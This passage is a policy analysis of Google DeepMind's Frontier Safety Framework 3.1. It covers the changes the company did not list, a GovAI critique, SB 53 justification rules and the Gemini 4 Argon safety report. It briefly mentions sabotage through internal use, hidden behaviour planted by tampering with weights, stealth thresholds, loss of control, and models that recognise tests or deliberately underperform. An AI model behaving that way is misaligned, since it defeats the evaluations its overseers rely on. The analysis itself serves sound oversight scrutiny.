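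Raising an alert threshold after a model reaches it can be the right response. If an alert depends on a set of hacking challenges that every new model solves, the company no longer learns anything from it, and a harder set would be more useful. The risk is that the company postpones the warning each time a model sets it off. The company must also judge that the model's risks remain acceptable, but the Framework doesn't require a governance body to approve the new threshold or the company to publish it.

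The switch from "large scale" to "high-risk" internal deployments is harder to classify. The company never defined "large scale". It defines "high-risk" deployments as employees' use of a model in ways that could enable severe threats, and its examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating AI research. If five engineers let a model write the code that controls access to Google's data centres, the deployment is small but high-risk, so it would now need a review if the model had reached the relevant threshold. Having 50,000 employees use the same model to summarise meetings probably wouldn't require one.

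The new test is better targeted at sabotage, which was the company's main worry about internal use. But it depends on knowing what employees do with a model. Some employees given a model to summarise meetings may start using it for training code, and the company would have to notice that the deployment had become high-risk. The company could easily have added a sentence explaining why it preferred the new test, which would have made it look thoughtful.

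### Improvements the company didn't mention

The company also left several stricter measures out of its list of changes. For example, it extended its security measures to cover unauthorised modification of model weights, whereas version 3.0 had covered only theft. An intruder who tampers with a model could remove its safeguards or plant hidden behaviour, and Google might then deploy the altered model.

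Version 3.1 also made the acceptance criteria firmer. Under version 3.0, a model that had reached a CCL was acceptable "if, for example," certain conditions held, which left room for other routes to approval. Version 3.1 keeps the conditions but drops "for example". It also fixes the nearly circular test for misuse, because the company now considers how effective the safeguards are. The company still doesn't state how much risk is acceptable.

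Dropping "reliably" is a small loosening of a different kind. The company had written that it believed its process would let it "reliably prevent" the deployment of models that pose unacceptable risks, and it now writes only "prevent". This doesn't change the process. The new wording may be more honest about how much anyone can promise, but the company now expresses less confidence in its safeguards, and readers might have liked an explanation.

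The unlisted edits strengthen some commitments and weaken others, so the list looks more like a summary of the new headings and concepts than an attempt to hide retreats. Whoever wrote it seems not to have gone through the old text sentence by sentence. All six entries describe something the company introduced, included, incorporated or outlined, and none reports a deletion.

### The assessment from GovAI

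The GovAI researcher, writing in a personal capacity, called version 3.1 "a meaningful improvement". The researcher thought managing risks before they become severe was good practice and that other companies should consider doing the same. Level 2+ seemed especially valuable to the researcher because people increasingly recognise insiders as a serious threat to AI companies. The researcher also found the five-step account of risk management easier to follow than the old one, though many of its elements weren't new.

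The criticisms are mostly about vagueness. The researcher considered the threshold for stealth and situational awareness arguably the most important TCL to get right, but found its definition "notably vague" and saw no indication of which tests would show that a model had reached it. Google DeepMind also wrote that it might involve outside experts "as needed", without specifying when, in what role, or with what information. Anthropic, by comparison, had said it would seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. The researcher wanted Google DeepMind to justify its choice of thresholds better and to report the overall level of risk from its models.

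These criticisms seem right. The new governance section, which the researcher called thin, has three sentences about clearly defined responsibilities and escalation procedures. It doesn't name any body or office, although version 2.0 had named three councils.

The researcher's summary covers the same changes as the company's six entries. It omits the looser rules on testing, the change from a yearly update to a yearly review, and the loss of the second misalignment level. The researcher was writing a short post and may have noticed these edits but thought them minor. But a company's list probably influences which changes even specialists discuss, so its omissions matter more than they would if everyone compared the old and new versions.

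### Whether the list is a "justification"

Version 3.1 was the Framework's first revision since California's SB 53 began to require a published justification for any material modification. On a generous reading, the company met this duty on the day of publication. It released the new text and the list together, and the law sets no standard for a justification. The company gave a purpose for the CBRN threshold and for level 2+, which are among the most substantial additions. It could call the merger of two domains a reorganisation, and argue that the unlisted edits were too small to be material or had too little to do with the catastrophic risks the law covers.

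On a stricter reading, a justification has to give a reason for the particular modification. An entry such as "Included more detail on our risk management process" describes a change without giving a reason for it, and the company can't have justified a change that it didn't mention. Some of the unlisted edits look material. The company changed which internal uses of its models need a review, and the law requires frameworks to cover risks from internal use. It also changed the conditions for reassessing a model.

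The law also requires developers to publish the justification "clearly and conspicuously". The list is on page 17 of a twenty-page document. Google DeepMind's web page on the Framework gives the date of version 3.1 but doesn't describe any changes, and the edited post covers only two of the list's six entries.

The generous reading works fairly well for the changes with a stated purpose, because legislators who set no standard can hardly have expected a long explanation of each one, but it works badly for changes the list doesn't mention. If the new rules on reassessing models or reviewing internal deployments are material, it's hard to see how a list that omits them could justify them. The statute doesn't define "material". In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, still treated the law's implementation as a set of choices for California to make.

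### From April to December 2026

Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published another version of the Framework by early December 2026. In late September, Rijo found that version 3.1 was still the newest on the company's list. Anthropic published three revisions of its own policy between late April and July, each with a redline. Under its reworded promise, Google DeepMind is due to review the Framework by April 2027 but doesn't have to change it.

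Google applied the new thresholds in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which came out in October along with a post about the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The report's table of contents lists TCL assessments for CBRN risks and loss of control, but only CCL assessments for cyber and manipulation, which matches version 3.1. The CBRN assessment has about five pages on the CCL and one on the TCL. The loss of control assessment has about four pages on the TCL, which Google DeepMind had moved to the lower category of harm, and two on the CCLs, which are in the higher category.

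Some of the report goes beyond what the company promised in the Framework. It has sections on independent external testing for all three misuse domains, whereas version 3.1 says only that the company will involve outside experts as needed. This partly answers the GovAI researcher's criticism in practice, although the company can still omit such testing next time. The CBRN chapter also has a section on models that recognise a test or deliberately underperform in it, a problem version 3.1 doesn't mention.

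Google also addressed whether AI is speeding up AI research, the subject of the acceleration CCL. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but reported that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, it had relied on a set of short research tasks to judge this CCL.

The Argon report has no heading about changes to the Framework, or to how Google applies it, in its overview of the Framework assessment or its sections on individual risks. Google had begun the Gemini 3 Pro report with the dates of the Framework's three versions up to then, and gave a reason there for the redrawn thresholds that was missing from the September post. The Argon report puts the assessments of machine learning R&D and misalignment under "Loss of Control", which isn't the name of any domain in version 3.1.
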